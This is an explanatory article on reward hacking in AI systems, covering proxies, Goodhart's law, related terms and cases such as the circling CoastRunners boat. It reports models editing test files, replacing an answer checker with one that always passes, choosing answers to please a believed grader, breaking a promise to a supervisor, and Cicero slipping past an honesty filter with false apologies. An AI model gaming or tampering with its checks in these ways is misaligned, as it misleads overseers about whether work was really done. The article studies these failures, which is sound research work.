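# Reward hacking: scoring well on a reward function without achieving its goal

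## Rewards, proxies and intended goals

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on the reward it is trained to maximise by exploiting something its designers did not intend, and so fails at the goal the reward stood for. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error, and researchers now apply it to chatbots and coding agents as well as to robots and game-playing programs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models go wrong, similarly defines it as improving a measured objective by exploiting "omissions or artifacts" without improving the outcome people wanted. Under both definitions, ordinary training can produce reward hacking without any malice or planning by the system.

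### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning puts an agent (the system in training) into an environment, which may be a real room, a video game or a stream of questions from users. At each step the agent observes the environment's current state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward, which is calculated by the reward function. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which is now usually a neural network.

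Training optimizes the total reward across a whole run of the loop, not the reward for any one step. A chess program can therefore give up a piece to win twenty moves later. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) accordingly separates the reward at a given moment from the value of a state, which is the reward the agent can expect to accumulate from that state on.

In one common method for training language models, the model makes several attempts at the same task, the reward function scores each attempt, and the software averages the scores. It then updates the policy to make attempts that scored above the average more likely and attempts that scored below it less likely. The update depends only on each attempt, its probability under the policy, and its score, so what the designers wanted affects the policy only through the scores.

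*Principles of Robot Autonomy* states that a reward signal "defines the goal of the agent", which is accurate as a description of the mathematics. The intended goal is what the designers want done. It is separate from the reward signal and exists in their heads or at best in a document.

Training can also produce behaviour that nobody suggested, which is much of its appeal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, describes an example from AlphaGo, the program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked so wrong that some players suspected the operator had made a mistake, but it helped win the game. The same kind of search will also find a loophole if the loophole scores better. Restricting it to strategies the designers already had in mind would make it safer but far less useful.

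### Why designers train on proxies

Reward hacking would not matter if the reward function matched the intended goal exactly, but it almost never does. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) set up the problem in the usual way. They assume a true reward, which would score behaviour by the intended goal. Because nobody has access to it, they train on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it.

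Sometimes an agent reaches the goal too rarely to learn from it. An untrained robot moving at random will practically never put a mug in the sink, so if that were all it was rewarded for, it would keep receiving zero reward and learn nothing. Designers therefore reward progress. In an example from Dharna and colleagues, a home robot earns reward for actions that bring the mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. These intermediate rewards make learning possible, but an agent can also collect them without reaching the goal. A boat in a racing game, for example, circled for points and never finished the course.

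In other cases the goal is clear but takes too long to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. The designers would like to score the robot by how happy a user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Training may require scores for too many attempts to inspect each one this way, so the designers settle for a quicker check, such as whether there is any visible dirt on the floor.

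Some goals are hard to write down. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the examples of truthfulness and safety, which have no simple algorithmic definition. They add that people's true preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe.

Proxies come in several forms. The oldest is a formula that a designer writes by hand, using measures such as points in a game, distance to a target, or the number of objects a camera detects. For code and mathematics, an automatic test can instead run the model's code against a set of checks or compare its final answer with the known one. These tests can be cheated, even though they involve no opinion, because they miss anything they don't check. For example, a test that checks only the final answer gives the same mark to a correct answer reached by sound reasoning and to a lucky guess with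 invented reasoning.

For qualities like helpfulness or good style, developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score replies. They fit the scores so that the gap between two replies predicts how often people would prefer the higher-scoring one. With the standard formula, a gap of zero means an even chance, a gap of one means about 73 per cent, and a gap of two means about 88 per cent. The language model then trains against these scores, so people don't have to judge each reply. Some developers replace the human raters with an AI judge, which is cheaper, but Wang and colleagues note that the judge's blind spots then become part of the reward.

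Unlike a hand-written formula, a reward model can become less reliable as training changes the language model. It was trained on raters' comparisons of replies from an early version of the language model, so it has to extrapolate as later replies drift away from those. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Ackermann and colleagues observe that the penalty also slows learning, and that some recent developers have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards.

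### A robot that hides the toys

Dharna and colleagues give the example of a house robot whose designers want everything put back where it belongs but reward it for how little clutter is visible. The robot might therefore hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

Suppose designers want a robot to put five toys in a toy box. Counting the toys in the box would take a second camera, so they use the one on the ceiling and set the reward at minus one for each toy still visible when time runs out. The true value, which is what the designers care about, is the number of toys in the box, but the training software never receives it. The robot has time to put three toys away, which gives a reward of −2 and a true value of 3. It can push all five under the sofa in less time, which gives a higher reward of 0 but a true value of 0.

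| Behaviour | Toys visible at the end | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Put toys away properly | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| Push all five under the sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training favors the sofa because using it earns a reward of 0, while tidying properly earns −2. Suppose that at some stage the policy tidies properly in half of its attempts and uses the sofa in the other half, for an average reward of −1. Proper tidying scores one point below that average, so it becomes less likely, and using the sofa scores one point above it, so it becomes more likely. Once the policy uses the sofa nine times in ten, the average reward has risen to −0.2, while the average true value has fallen from 1.5 to 0.3. When the policy always uses the sofa, both averages are 0. A designer who tracked only the reward would see it rise steadily to its maximum.

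The reward was still a reasonable choice. Without the sofa, each toy put in the box raises both the reward and the true value by one. The proxy matched the goal for every way of tidying the designers had imagined. It failed because they had not foreseen the robot pushing toys under the sofa, which training could reinforce only after the robot had happened to do it.

Giving the robot more time would not fully fix this either. If it had time to box all five toys, it would also score 0, so a tidy room and a stuffed sofa would earn the same reward, and which one training produced would depend on which was easier to learn. Wang and colleagues treat this as a general property of proxies, which reduce many different outcomes to one number and so give the same score to outcomes that people would never confuse.

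The obvious fix is to reward the robot for each toy it drops into the box. The robot can then no longer use the sofa to earn reward, but it can earn more by tipping the box out and filling it again. Amodei and colleagues make the same point about their office-cleaning robot, which might create messes if it were rewarded for cleaning them up.

### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered this pattern well before machine learning researchers did. Research published by the Bank of England in 1970, to which the economist Charles Goodhart contributed, found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. If the relationship held, the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates alone, and it used the finding as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending. It lifted them in 1971. Within two years broad money, the measure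 that includes interest-bearing deposits, was growing far faster than the relationship predicted. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart attributed much of the growth to the change of regime itself, because banks that were free to compete had begun to offer much better rates on deposits, which they had not done in the period the data covered.

Goodhart noticed that relationships of this kind also broke down abroad, in most developed countries, between 1972 and 1974. The worst breakdown almost always affected the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its guide. He wrote in a half-joking footnote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper in 1975, according to the trade publication Central Banking. Most people now know Goodhart's law in a later, broader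 wording that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The toy robot fits that wording closely. Visible toys were a good measure of tidiness until they became the target.

In economics, Goodhart's law works through people who change their behaviour when the rules change. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) applies the law to machine learning in that form. It models people who know which facts a scoring algorithm uses, as credit applicants might, and who can alter those facts at a cost. Other things equal, they have most reason to alter whatever the algorithm weights most heavily, which biases its predictions. In reward hacking, by contrast, the trained system itself does the gaming, and it doesn't need to know the rules, because blind trial and error finds the gap between the reward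 and the goal.

### How reward hacking became a research problem

Reward hacking was known before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was published in 2016. Evolutionary algorithms, which develop solutions by mutation and selection, had for years produced answers that were formally correct but useless. In one case the paper cites, a circuit meant to keep time evolved into a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. A small theoretical literature had also studied "wireheading", in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed reward hacking as one of five practical problems, along with harmful side effects, oversight with limited resources, safe exploration and robustness to unfamiliar situations. Six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote the paper for mainstream machine learning researchers and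 included proposals for experiments.

They also took on a natural objection, that each case is just a designer's blunder and the remedy is to write a better reward next time. Their answer was that the blunders have common causes, and they listed six:

- Partially observed goals: the robot can check that an office is clean only through imperfect sensors, so its designers reward what the sensors report, and a robot that closes its eyes reports no mess.
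- Complicated systems: the more complex the agent and the more strategies it has available, the likelier it is that some exploitable flaw exists, just as longer programs contain more bugs.
- Abstract rewards: a reward that refers to a concept may need a neural network to recognise the concept, and such networks can give absurdly high scores to odd inputs.
- Goodhart's law: a cleaning robot's use of bleach may track how much it cleans, until bleach earns the reward and the robot pours it down the drain.
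- Feedback loops: a system that shows popular advertisements in larger type makes them more popular still, until clicks no longer indicate which advertisements are useful.
- Environmental embedding: some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough reach could tamper with that device.

The categories overlap. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls feedback loops a special case of Goodhart's law, and the toy robot belongs under both partially observed goals and Goodhart's law. The list works well as a guide to where problems might arise, but it supports the claim of common causes with examples rather than a proof.

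Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that reward hacking might not arise in the relatively simple systems of the time, or that developers could fix it in testing without much harm. They expected it to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. They added that an agent that has found an easy source of high reward will tend to keep using it.

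## What makes behaviour reward hacking

Checking whether reward hacking has become more common, as Amodei and colleagues expected, requires some way of deciding which cases count. Dharna and colleagues describe reward hacking as finding "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward", but a brilliant move in a board game can fit that description too. A stricter test has four conditions, and a case has to meet all of them:

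1. Some process is optimising a score.
2. The behaviour scores well.
3. The behaviour fails the intended goal.
4. The behaviour scores well because the score and the goal come apart.

Reward hacking can arise from optimising processes other than reinforcement learning. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "optimising" for any search that tends to move towards higher-scoring behaviour, whether or not it reaches the best possible score. In one of its opening examples, universities rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings.

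The behaviour need not earn the maximum score, but it has to score well enough for the optimising process to favour it, which usually means scoring better than an honest attempt. The last condition is that the points come from a mismatch between the score and the goal, not from the work the designers wanted to measure.

The toy-tidying robot meets all four conditions. Training was raising its reward, and putting toys under the sofa earned more than tidying them properly. The toy box stayed empty, and the robot scored well only because the ceiling camera could not see under the sofa.

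### Removing one condition at a time

Suppose a dog pushes all five toys under the sofa while the robot is charging. As before, the camera counts no toys and the box is empty. This is only a measurement error, because no process was working to lower the count.

Now suppose the robot drives into the sofa and gets stuck, with all five toys still on the floor. It has failed at the goal and its reward is low, at −5, so this is an ordinary failure. Ordinary failures are easier to deal with than reward hacks because the low score alerts the designers.

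Behaviour that scores well and also achieves the goal is welcome ingenuity rather than reward hacking, even if it looks strange. The usual example is AlphaGo's Move 37, a shoulder hit, which presses on an opponent's stone from diagonally above. David Silver, who was with the AlphaGo team in Seoul, recalled in an interview that Go players learn to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board. AlphaGo played this one on the fifth. Marc Lanctot, who watched with colleagues in London, told Dharna and colleagues that his group spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would unfold. Nobody at DeepMind had intended the move, but it helped AlphaGo win, which was the goal.

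The same collection describes a poker strategy that looked even more like a mistake. Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held $100 or $200. Good players had long avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players. The bets worked, and professionals now use them more often.

Surprising behaviour, or behaviour that looks like bad play, is therefore not evidence of reward hacking. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) says this makes the problem difficult, because designers have to separate loopholes from creative solutions like AlphaGo's Move 37. In Go, they can do this after the game by checking who won, since the rules define the goal. For most tasks, somebody who knows what they wanted has to inspect the result.

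### When the reward was right: the coin-running agent

A system can also learn to pursue the wrong goal when its reward function is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

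This reward had no loophole, because the agent earned it by collecting the coin, which was exactly what the designers wanted. The agent scored well in training, when it achieved the goal, and badly in the test, when it did not. It never scored well without achieving the goal, so its behaviour was not reward hacking. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in unfamiliar conditions keeps its skills but appears to optimise a different reward from the one its designers set.

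Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give an example in which the difference shows up in the score. They studied an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training it shared its simulated world with an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that one too and went on losing points, even though its past rewards were among the things it could observe. With reward hacking, the score would have risen as the behaviour went wrong. (When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is ordinary failure.)

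The remedies also differ. Rewriting CoinRun's reward would not help, because the agent is already rewarded only for reaching the coin. But Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went after the coin far more often when they placed it randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels.

It is less clear what the agent had learned. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that had trained with the coin always on the right got it in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. That small advantage might have come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. The agent may therefore have learned a habit of running right rather than a goal. Shah and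 colleagues' definition allows for this, because it requires only that an observer can view the behaviour as competent pursuit of some goal, not that the system represents that goal or has a "desire" for it.

The boundary between goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking also depends on what one counts as the specification. Shah and colleagues call a failure specification gaming if the designers' specification is flawed and goal misgeneralisation if it is correct. In CoinRun, the rule for awarding points was correct, but no training level separated the coin from the wall. Someone who counts the designers' choice of levels as part of the specification could call it flawed. The distinction is still useful because a designer who finds one of these failures needs to know whether to fix the reward or the training data.

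### The broken vase

Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over and still deliver the box to the right place.

Whether this is reward hacking depends first on what the goal was. If the designers only wanted the box moved, the robot succeeded. But few designers want only that, and Amodei and colleagues suggest that the stated objective should have been closer to performing the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". By that standard, the robot failed at part of the goal and the reward didn't reflect the failure, so the case looks much more like the toys under the sofa.

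The two cases still differ in where the points come from. The robot earned its reward by moving the box, as its designers wanted, and could have gone round the vase and earned the same reward slightly later. The toy robot did none of the work it was meant to do, and its method would have scored nothing if the camera could see under the sofa. Breaking the vase is therefore better classed as a side effect, meaning damage to something the reward leaves out, done while completing the task properly. The distinction is partly a matter of degree. If the reward depended mostly on speed, and the robot smashed through a row of vases to save time, most of its points would come from the gap between the reward and what the designers wanted.

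Amodei and colleagues attributed both side effects and reward hacking to a wrong objective function, but listed them separately because the objective is wrong in different ways. An objective that leads to side effects covers one task and implicitly gives no weight to anything else in the environment. In reward hacking, some easy solution maximises the objective but defeats its purpose.

There was also the practical reason that side effects are similar across very different tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so designers might train a general penalty for disturbing the surroundings on one task and reuse it on another. For reward hacking, the paper suggests other defences, such as combining several rewards, capping the total reward, or planting loopholes as trip wires that reveal when an agent has started to exploit them.

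Side effects and reward hacking can still overlap. One proposal for preventing side effects is to penalise the robot for having much influence over its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues point out that this penalty could give the robot a reason to destroy the vase, because it could then no longer break it later. That would meet all four conditions for reward hacking, with the safety penalty as the proxy.

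Whether behaviour counts as reward hacking can also depend on what the designers include in the goal, even when nothing gets broken. Meta's 2022 program Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in ordinary language before they move. Its developers trained it not to announce false plans. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that when an honest message would have hurt Cicero's position, a filter rejected the message and Cicero sent nothing. In the next round, he said, Cicero would quite often apologise for not having seen the other player's message in time, and the other player would often forgive it. This was good play if the goal was just to win, but if the goal included dealing honestly with allies, Cicero failed at that part, and its silence got past a safeguard that checked only the messages it sent.

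### Why no motive is required

None of the four conditions depends on what the system wants or knows. The evolved circuit that picked up a nearby computer's radio signal, instead of keeping time itself, had no representation of a clock, a test or an experimenter. Selection kept it because it scored well. Amodei and colleagues observe that, for the agent, even a bug in the code that computes the reward is part of how the environment works. Words like "cheat" and "exploit" therefore describe how a behaviour relates to the designers' goal, not the system's state of mind.

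Some language models, however, now write out reasoning about how their work will be scored, and researchers have needed a separate term for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) gives a definition of reward-seeking and a way to measure it. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Their definition of a grader covers anything that assesses the model, including a reward model in training, a test, or a monitor that watches the model in use.

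An accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives a simple example. The prompt asked a model for a random odd number, but it also contained metadata, apparently there by accident, describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. In its written reasoning the model settled on an even number, and it answered 4. The model was a checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) from a capabilities-focused run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers picked this transcript because it was striking, but on their tests for reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the same family took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts.

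The answer 4 counts as reward-seeking even if no such grader existed, because the definition depends on what the model believed. It would also be reward hacking only if a real grader gave it a high score.

A model can reward hack without seeking reward, and the reverse is also possible. A coding model might learn to mark every difficult test as skipped, so that the test never runs and never fails. Højmark and colleagues point out that this can be a narrow habit, which the model carries out without reasoning about rewards. They also do not count the boat that circled for points in a racing game as reward-seeking. Conversely, a reward-seeking model with an accurate grader will do what its designers want. Its behaviour becomes unreliable when the grader is flawed or absent, or when the model comes to believe that something else earns the reward.

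### How the researchers measured reward-seeking

A model that follows its grader and a model that follows its designers act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, researchers had to change what a model believed about its grader and check whether its behaviour changed too. Stating the new belief in the prompt works poorly because a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

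So Højmark and colleagues trained the model under study to hold the belief. They had a language model write thousands of documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, set in a world where the belief was true. They then trained the model on these documents the way models learn from ordinary text. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI model acting on it, so the model could not simply copy the behaviour.

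They chose beliefs about harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to build a Python list with a comprehension (a compact one-line expression) or a longer loop. This choice is useful here because it is a matter of taste. But a single belief gives an ambiguous result. If a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing them, it may be doing so to satisfy the grader, or because it has inferred that users like them too.

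The contrastive part of the method deals with that ambiguity. The researchers trained two copies of each model. The first learned that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and the second learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate of comprehensions in the second copy)

If both copies always follow the grader, the first always writes comprehensions and the second never does, so the gap is 100 points. If both always follow the users, the gap is −100. If the new beliefs make no difference, the gap is 0. The researchers repeated the comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of users, and then with an invented European law.

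They applied this to two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed a set of tests, however it passed, and both models learned to edit the test files. One started from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. On short Python tasks, its average gap across the three comparisons rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. For the other, which started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that the Kimi model had learned to hack less thoroughly.

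The 86-point gap measures how strongly the model's choices depend on its beliefs about the grader. It is not a rate of cheating, since writing a comprehension harms nobody. The gap grew even though the synthetic documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the training taught something more general than one trick. The original model's gap of 33 points shows that it already tended to favour what it believed the grader would reward before anyone trained it to hack.

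Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on honesty. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool to get the access it needed, but it then needed that tool to finish the job. After training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late o3 checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time. When the documents instead had the grader rewarding honesty and the leadership wanting the task finished, it broke the promise 9 per cent of the time. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the model's honesty depended much more on the grader later in training.

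To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On the short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please the user leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attributed to weak training of that model. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from a single run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. The comparison of models before and after training in hacking is more reliable, because both versions of a model were given the same documents, so a quirk in the documents cannot easily explain why the gap widened.

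### Specification gaming, reward gaming, tampering and wireheading

Researchers use several other terms for reward hacking or for parts of it, and they don't use them consistently.

Specification gaming is the nearest synonym. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their examples are King Midas, whose wish for a golden touch turned his food to metal, and a student who copies another's homework to get a good mark. The term is slightly wider than reward hacking, because a wish or a written instruction can also be a specification. Dharna and colleagues treat the two terms as equivalent. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead uses "reward hacking" for what models learn from flawed rewards in training, and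 "specification gaming" for exploiting a flawed task when the model is in use, which includes flattering users.

"Reward gaming" can be another name for reward hacking. For example, one version of the paper by Skalse and colleagues is titled *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, but its introduction still uses the term "reward hacking" for the failures. Leike and colleagues use "reward gaming" more narrowly, for cases where an agent exploits a reward function that mistakenly gives high reward to bad behaviour, while the system that computes the reward runs as intended.

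Reward tampering means raising the reward by altering the process that computes or records it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides it into two kinds. The agent may change the reward function itself, by rewriting the code or corrupting the feedback that trains it, or it may distort the information that goes into the function. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, so a capable agent could in principle use it to give itself a high score. In an example from *RH-Detect* (2026), a collection of test cases for spotting reward hacking, a language model has a number puzzle to solve and access to the code that checks its answer. It replaces the check with one that always passes.

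Wireheading is an older word for much the same thing, and Amodei and colleagues describe reward hacking as a generalisation of it. The word recalls experiments of the 1950s in which researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats could stimulate themselves by pressing a button, and they pressed it so persistently that they forgot to eat and sleep.

Researchers differ over how tampering relates to reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues call it a special case. Leike and colleagues list it as one of two sources of reward hacking, alongside reward gaming. Everitt and colleagues come closest to treating tampering as a separate category, calling it "related to" reward hacking and explicitly excluding gaming from it. But they also describe reward hacking as covering unintended reward obtained for any reason, which would seem to include tampering.

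The main disagreement is over whether gaming and tampering can be clearly separated. Skalse and colleagues call the line between them "somewhat imprecise". If the description of the environment includes the state of a robot's camera, the designers could write a reward function that penalises covering the lens. If they don't, a robot that covers the lens is exploiting an omission in the reward function, which is gaming. Recent classifications support this view. *RH-Detect* classifies overwriting a grading function as reward tampering but modifying a test as "evaluation gaming", while Wang and colleagues group rewritten tests with reward tampering, as attacks on the environment where grading happens.

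Leike and colleagues still distinguish gaming from tampering for a practical reason. Designers need a more accurate reward function to prevent gaming, but they may need more secure software and hardware to prevent tampering, because even a perfect reward function doesn't help once the agent can overwrite it. Tampering that earns a high score without achieving the goal still meets all four conditions. It differs from gaming only in that the agent creates the gap between score and goal instead of finding one.

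### Five test cases

All five of these cases are invented.

1. A company trains a customer-support chatbot to close as many tickets as possible. The chatbot learns to send customers a question at three in the morning and to close the ticket if no reply comes within the hour. This is reward hacking. Training is pushing up the number of closed tickets, the number is high, and the customers still have their problems. The tickets count only because the measure ignores whether anyone got help.

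2. A warehouse robot earns reward for each parcel it delivers undamaged. It starts driving backwards through a disused loading bay, and the staff assume it has broken down. The parcels arrive intact and sooner than before. The robot has not failed at the goal, so this is ingenuity. If it also flattens a bicycle on the way, that is a side effect.

3. A farm robot earns reward for each ripe tomato it picks, and a person checks every one. In the training greenhouse all the ripe tomatoes grew along the sunny wall. In a new greenhouse the robot strips the sunny wall of green tomatoes, and its reward falls to zero. The score and the goal never came apart, since both went down together. This is goal misgeneralisation.

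4. A coding model writes a calendar program that passes all its developers' tests. Months later the program fails on 29 February, a date that no test covered. The tests did miss a failure, but the program passed them by calculating dates correctly, so its score did not come from the gap. This is an ordinary bug. If the program had stored the expected answers and returned those, it would have been reward hacking.

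5. A call centre's phone system has a faulty cable that cuts callers off, and the monthly report shows pleasingly short calls. Nobody is optimising the length of calls, so the report is merely misleading. Then a manager begins comparing the systems at ten call centres every quarter and replacing the others with copies of whichever has the shortest calls. The manager's choices are now an optimising process, and the faulty system wins because its dropped calls look like quickly solved problems. That is reward hacking, although no machine has learned anything.

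## Standard examples from reinforcement learning

Researchers have recorded many real cases that meet the same four conditions. Most come from video games and simulated robots, where an agent can practise millions of times using few resources and its failures hurt nobody. The most famous case is the boat that circled for points.

### CoastRunners

In the computer game CoastRunners, the player races a boat around a course against other boats. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the others. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes what happened when the company trained an agent to maximise that score.

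The team had assumed that a high score would mean a good race, so they had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players, and more than it could have scored by completing the course.

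A reward for hitting targets along a course may or may not get a boat to follow the course, depending on where the targets are and how soon they reappear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run lasts 100 seconds and each target is worth one point. A boat that follows the course hits 40 targets and scores 40 points. A boat that circles in the lagoon hits three targets every five seconds and scores 60. With the same reward function, circling would score only 15 points if the targets took 20 seconds to reappear, and 3 if they never did, so following the course would be the better strategy.

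A designer could therefore read the reward function carefully and still miss the problem. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had lacked a lagoon. They conclude that designers have to examine the whole environment, not just the reward.

Clark and Amodei suggested three approaches, though they did not report a fix. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate the agent's runs, and even a small number of ratings might have stopped the circling. An agent could also learn from many similar games that the goal of a race is usually to finish. They warned that if many of those games had a small penalty for leaving the road, the agent might wrongly treat leaving the road as unimportant where the stakes were higher. Human ratings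 can also go wrong, as in a later experiment where a robot hand learned only to look as if it was grasping an object.

### Rewards that refill

The lagoon kept yielding points because the targets came back. Enemy shields also came back, and gave repeated rewards, in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a benchmark that uses the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit in a small army, which fights an army controlled by the game's built-in AI. The goal is to win as many battles as possible. The benchmark has an option to reward only wins (+1) and losses (−1), but by default it also rewards agents for damaging and killing enemies. In the settings that *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, killing an enemy unit earns 10 points and winning the battle earns 200.

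The damage reward covered shields as well as health, and the shields of one race in the game, the Protoss, recharge. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this. When they could kill a Protoss unit, they instead let its shields recover and then damaged them again.

The agents can kill each enemy only once, but while it is alive they can keep earning reward by shooting its shield until the battle ends. They can also delay the kill and still collect the bonus for it, as long as they kill the enemy before time runs out. The developers patched the exploit. Rewarding only wins and losses would also have removed it, but the agents would then have had to learn from a single number at the end of each battle.

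An agent can also collect a refilling reward just by watching. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, an adventure game in which a player may press buttons tens of thousands of times before achieving anything important. To encourage exploration, he rewarded the agent for reaching screens it had not seen before. The software compared each screen with shrunken copies of earlier ones. If none was similar enough, it rewarded the agent and saved a copy of the new screen.

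This worked at first, and the agent quickly left the room where the game begins. Once outdoors, it got stuck in a part of the starting town with animated water, flowers and walking characters. Their movements kept producing screens that the software counted as new, so the agent could earn a steady reward by staying there, which was much easier than reaching the next town. Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

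Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, because an agent that earns reward for novelty can get stuck in front of anything that keeps changing. Dharna and colleagues point out that the failure required the combination of a reward for novelty, random animation, and an agent that observed raw pixels. An agent that registered only that there were flowers would not have gotten stuck there, although it might have found another source of novelty in what it did register.

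### Staying near the surface in NetHack

To win NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player has to descend through more than 50 levels, find the Amulet of Yendor and climb back out, which players call ascending. Agents almost never ascend, so researchers commonly train them on the game's own score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. The reward at each step is the change in the score.

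According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents in the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge learned to "camp" in the early levels and kill monsters there instead of making progress towards ascension. The organisers' report, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), explains why this could improve an agent's ranking. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions, then by median score, and then by mean score. No agent came close to ascending, so the median effectively decided the order. Agents also had to play a different kind of character in each game, and some kinds were weak. Keeping weak characters alive raises the median more than a few very high scores with a strong character, and the early levels have fewer dangerous monsters. However, agents that don't explore run out of food, and many of them starved.

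The organisers knew that the score was an imperfect measure of good play. Better players do generally score higher, and the average score in a sample of 20,000 games won by humans was 6.98 million. But a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts deliberately try to win with a low score. The winning entry's median score was 5,300, which the organisers describe as only just above a beginner's.

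This case is less clear-cut than the boat. The top three entries were handwritten programs that used no learning, and Hambro and colleagues describe the restriction to the upper levels as intentional. So the entrants probably did some of the optimising themselves, by adjusting their programs to climb the leaderboard. That still counts as reward hacking, but it is weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning does by itself.

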